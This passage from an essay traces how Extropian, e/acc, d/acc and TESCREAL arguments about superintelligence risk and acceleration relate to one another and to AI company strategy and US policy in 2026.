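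At least one Extropian recognised the resemblance to effective accelerationism (e/acc). Giulio Prisco, who joined the Extropians in the 1990s, wrote in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023) that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" and was about everything Extropians used to discuss on their mailing lists. His enthusiasm shows that an Extropian could feel at home in e/acc, but it doesn't show that Extropians inspired it. The encyclopedia article *Effective accelerationism* describes the movement as "heavily rooted" in transhumanism and extropianism, but also states that its precise origins are unclear, which fits the evidence better.

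Kurzweil is the clearest link between the earlier dispute and accelerationism. He was More's ally against Joy in 2000, and Andreessen defined accelerationism as deliberately fulfilling Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that each technological advance speeds up the next. But Andreessen left out Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. Andreessen's patron saints also include Hayek and Nietzsche, two of More's favourite authors, but not More. Much of the resemblance between Andreessen's views and More's may therefore come from reading the same books.

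### How "build it safely first" became a business plan

AI companies now use much the same argument Yudkowsky made in 2001 to justify building a technology they consider dangerous. Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company argues that if "powerful AI is coming regardless," it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

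The companies have changed the argument in two ways. Yudkowsky thought programmers would need a deep theory of Friendliness before they could succeed, but the companies build systems first and study them as they go. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to start a war, whereas the companies are in a hurry largely because they are competing with one another. Each can truthfully tell the public that its rivals would continue if it stopped, and by continuing it lets them say the same.

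Whether a careful company should join the race depends on how its rivals react. Suppose a careless company would otherwise build the first superintelligence, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. A careful company enters and has a 40 percent chance of getting there first, with a risk of only 10 percent. If the added competition raises the careless company's risk to 35 percent, the total risk falls to 25 percent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 35), and entering was a good idea. If competition raises it to 45 percent, the total is 31 percent, and entering made matters worse. These figures are invented, and they leave out other benefits of being at the frontier, such as the chance to study the most capable systems and to influence the law. But nobody has reliable figures, so calling the decision a "calculated" bet overstates how well anyone can estimate the odds.

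Accelerationists distrust the companies' motives. Verdon told Fridman that talk of doom might help established firms obtain rules that keep out competitors. The New Atlantis reported similar suspicions after executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement in May 2023 about the "risk of extinction from AI". Max More had the same worry about a central department of AI. This worry is a good reason to read a company's proposed rules carefully, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits.

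### Who is closest to Joy now?

The views of people who campaign to stop superintelligence are closer to Joy's than to those Yudkowsky and Bostrom held in 2001. Like Joy, Yudkowsky and MIRI now want limits on knowledge and international enforcement, though they would not restrict genetics or nanotechnology.

Other campaigners have attached a political condition to a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The second condition fits Hughes's views better than Yudkowsky's. It would also make the ban hard to lift, because the public might reject even a safe superintelligence. People who share More's concern about those dying in the meantime will see that as a serious drawback,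 while those who think the public has a right to refuse will not.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, tried to find a position between the two sides. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen's manifesto the month after it appeared, and thanked Nate Soares of MIRI, among others, for reviewing the draft. He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology in general but made an exception for superintelligent AI. A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) summarised his fear that people who built such AI in the wrong way might bring about "doom, or irreversible human disempowerment".

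Buterin named his alternative d/acc, with the "d" standing for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The differential part is essentially Bostrom's policy on the order in which technologies should be developed. The decentralised part is directed against Bostrom's remedies, such as global surveillance and pre-emptive force. In a passage that Unchained quotes, Buterin complained that both sides had "far too many plans" that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power". The complaint applies particularly well to Yudkowsky's early hopes for a single Friendly AI.

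The combination works best for defences that ordinary people can use themselves and that are hard to turn into weapons. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects people from an engineered plague whoever released it, and it requires no government surveillance. The combination works less well where attack is much easier than defence. If one person in a million would misuse a tool that could kill millions, giving it to everyone guarantees a disaster, and restricting it may be the only protection. AI is a difficult case because a system that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them.

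Buterin accepted that defences might not arrive in time. In his 2025 essay he proposed a temporary form of relinquishment as a last resort, in which governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running, so that no single body could abuse this power. Bill Hibbard had suggested similar chips in 2003. Dividing control in this way would make it harder to act quickly in an emergency, because the bodies would first have to agree.

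In *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a spring 2026 episode of the a16z crypto show, a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm, Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can steer acceleration. Sandberg's historical cases suggest that people sometimes can. If Verdon is right that controlling a complex society is practically impossible, d/acc and regulation both fail, but so does any deliberate attempt to speed up technology in a useful direction.

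### The TESCREAL dispute

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres think both sides of the quarrel share a single ideology. In a 2024 article they grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading through and remaking the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. They traced these movements to 20th-century eugenics and argued that the pursuit of AGI serves the movements' vision of utopia while harming people alive now. They wanted researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test, and to give up trying to build one that does everything. This is also a kind of relinquishment, narrower than Joy's and broader than Kurzweil's.

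Torres applied the idea to e/acc in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres would place accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across, and both some three feet from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as worker exploitation and biased algorithms. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the software engineer Molly White similarly treated accelerationism and effective altruism as cover for the technology industry's usual impulses.

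This describes the two sides' ultimate hopes fairly accurately. Yudkowsky said in January 2026 that he and the other debaters differed about facts, not values. But it describes their policies poorly, because one side wants states to destroy illegal data centres and the other wants nobody to slow down at all. White's explanation also fits the accelerationist investors better than it fits Yudkowsky, whose proposals would close most of the AI industry.

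Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the label treats overlapping movements that often disagree as a conspiracy, and that it obscures a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Bell and Taillandier's history, which begins with British socialists in the 1920s, supports the objection about the left-wing tradition. It doesn't refute the charge about eugenics, because Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But these origins can't settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, or whether a public health service should pay for a treatment that slows ageing.

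The label is hardest to apply to Hughes, because he wanted human enhancement and also wanted voters to control it. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, distinguishes Hughes's techno-progressives, who consider the effects on society at large, from libertarians, who stress each person's right to upgrade. But he thinks transhumanists in general pay too little attention to the capitalist economy in which companies develop these technologies. Hughes made much the same criticism of the Extropians in 2002.

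The democratic complaint is strongest against people who would let a few companies decide. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accuses e/acc of dismissing anyone who disagrees as a "decel" or "doomer" standing in the way of humanity's destiny. Verdon would reply that he wants competition among many developers, which is the opposite of authoritarian rule. But customers can influence only the products they buy. Someone who never uses AI would share the risk of a catastrophe but have no say in a decision left to markets. The same is true when a careful company decides for everyone that the risk is worth taking.

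### The divide in late 2026

The e/acc movement has faded. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 LessWrong post, attributes this to AI becoming normal. Enthusiasm for AI had set accelerationists apart when few people cared about it, but no longer did once everybody used it, and many people now associated AI with lost jobs and mediocre products. One commenter thought e/acc had faded because it had got the unregulated technology industry it wanted.

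That is only partly right about the United States. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. But in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and an October analysis in *Lawfare* described the government's new arrangements as licensing in practice. Accelerationists had objected to officials deciding which models the public could use, and officials were now doing so without a licensing law.

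Several heads of AI companies have publicly supported slowing down. In September the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support was an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work could proceed without one. A company can still slow down alone, but the companies themselves argue that this would leave the frontier to less careful rivals. To slow down together, they may need legal protection from a government that says it opposes robust regulation.
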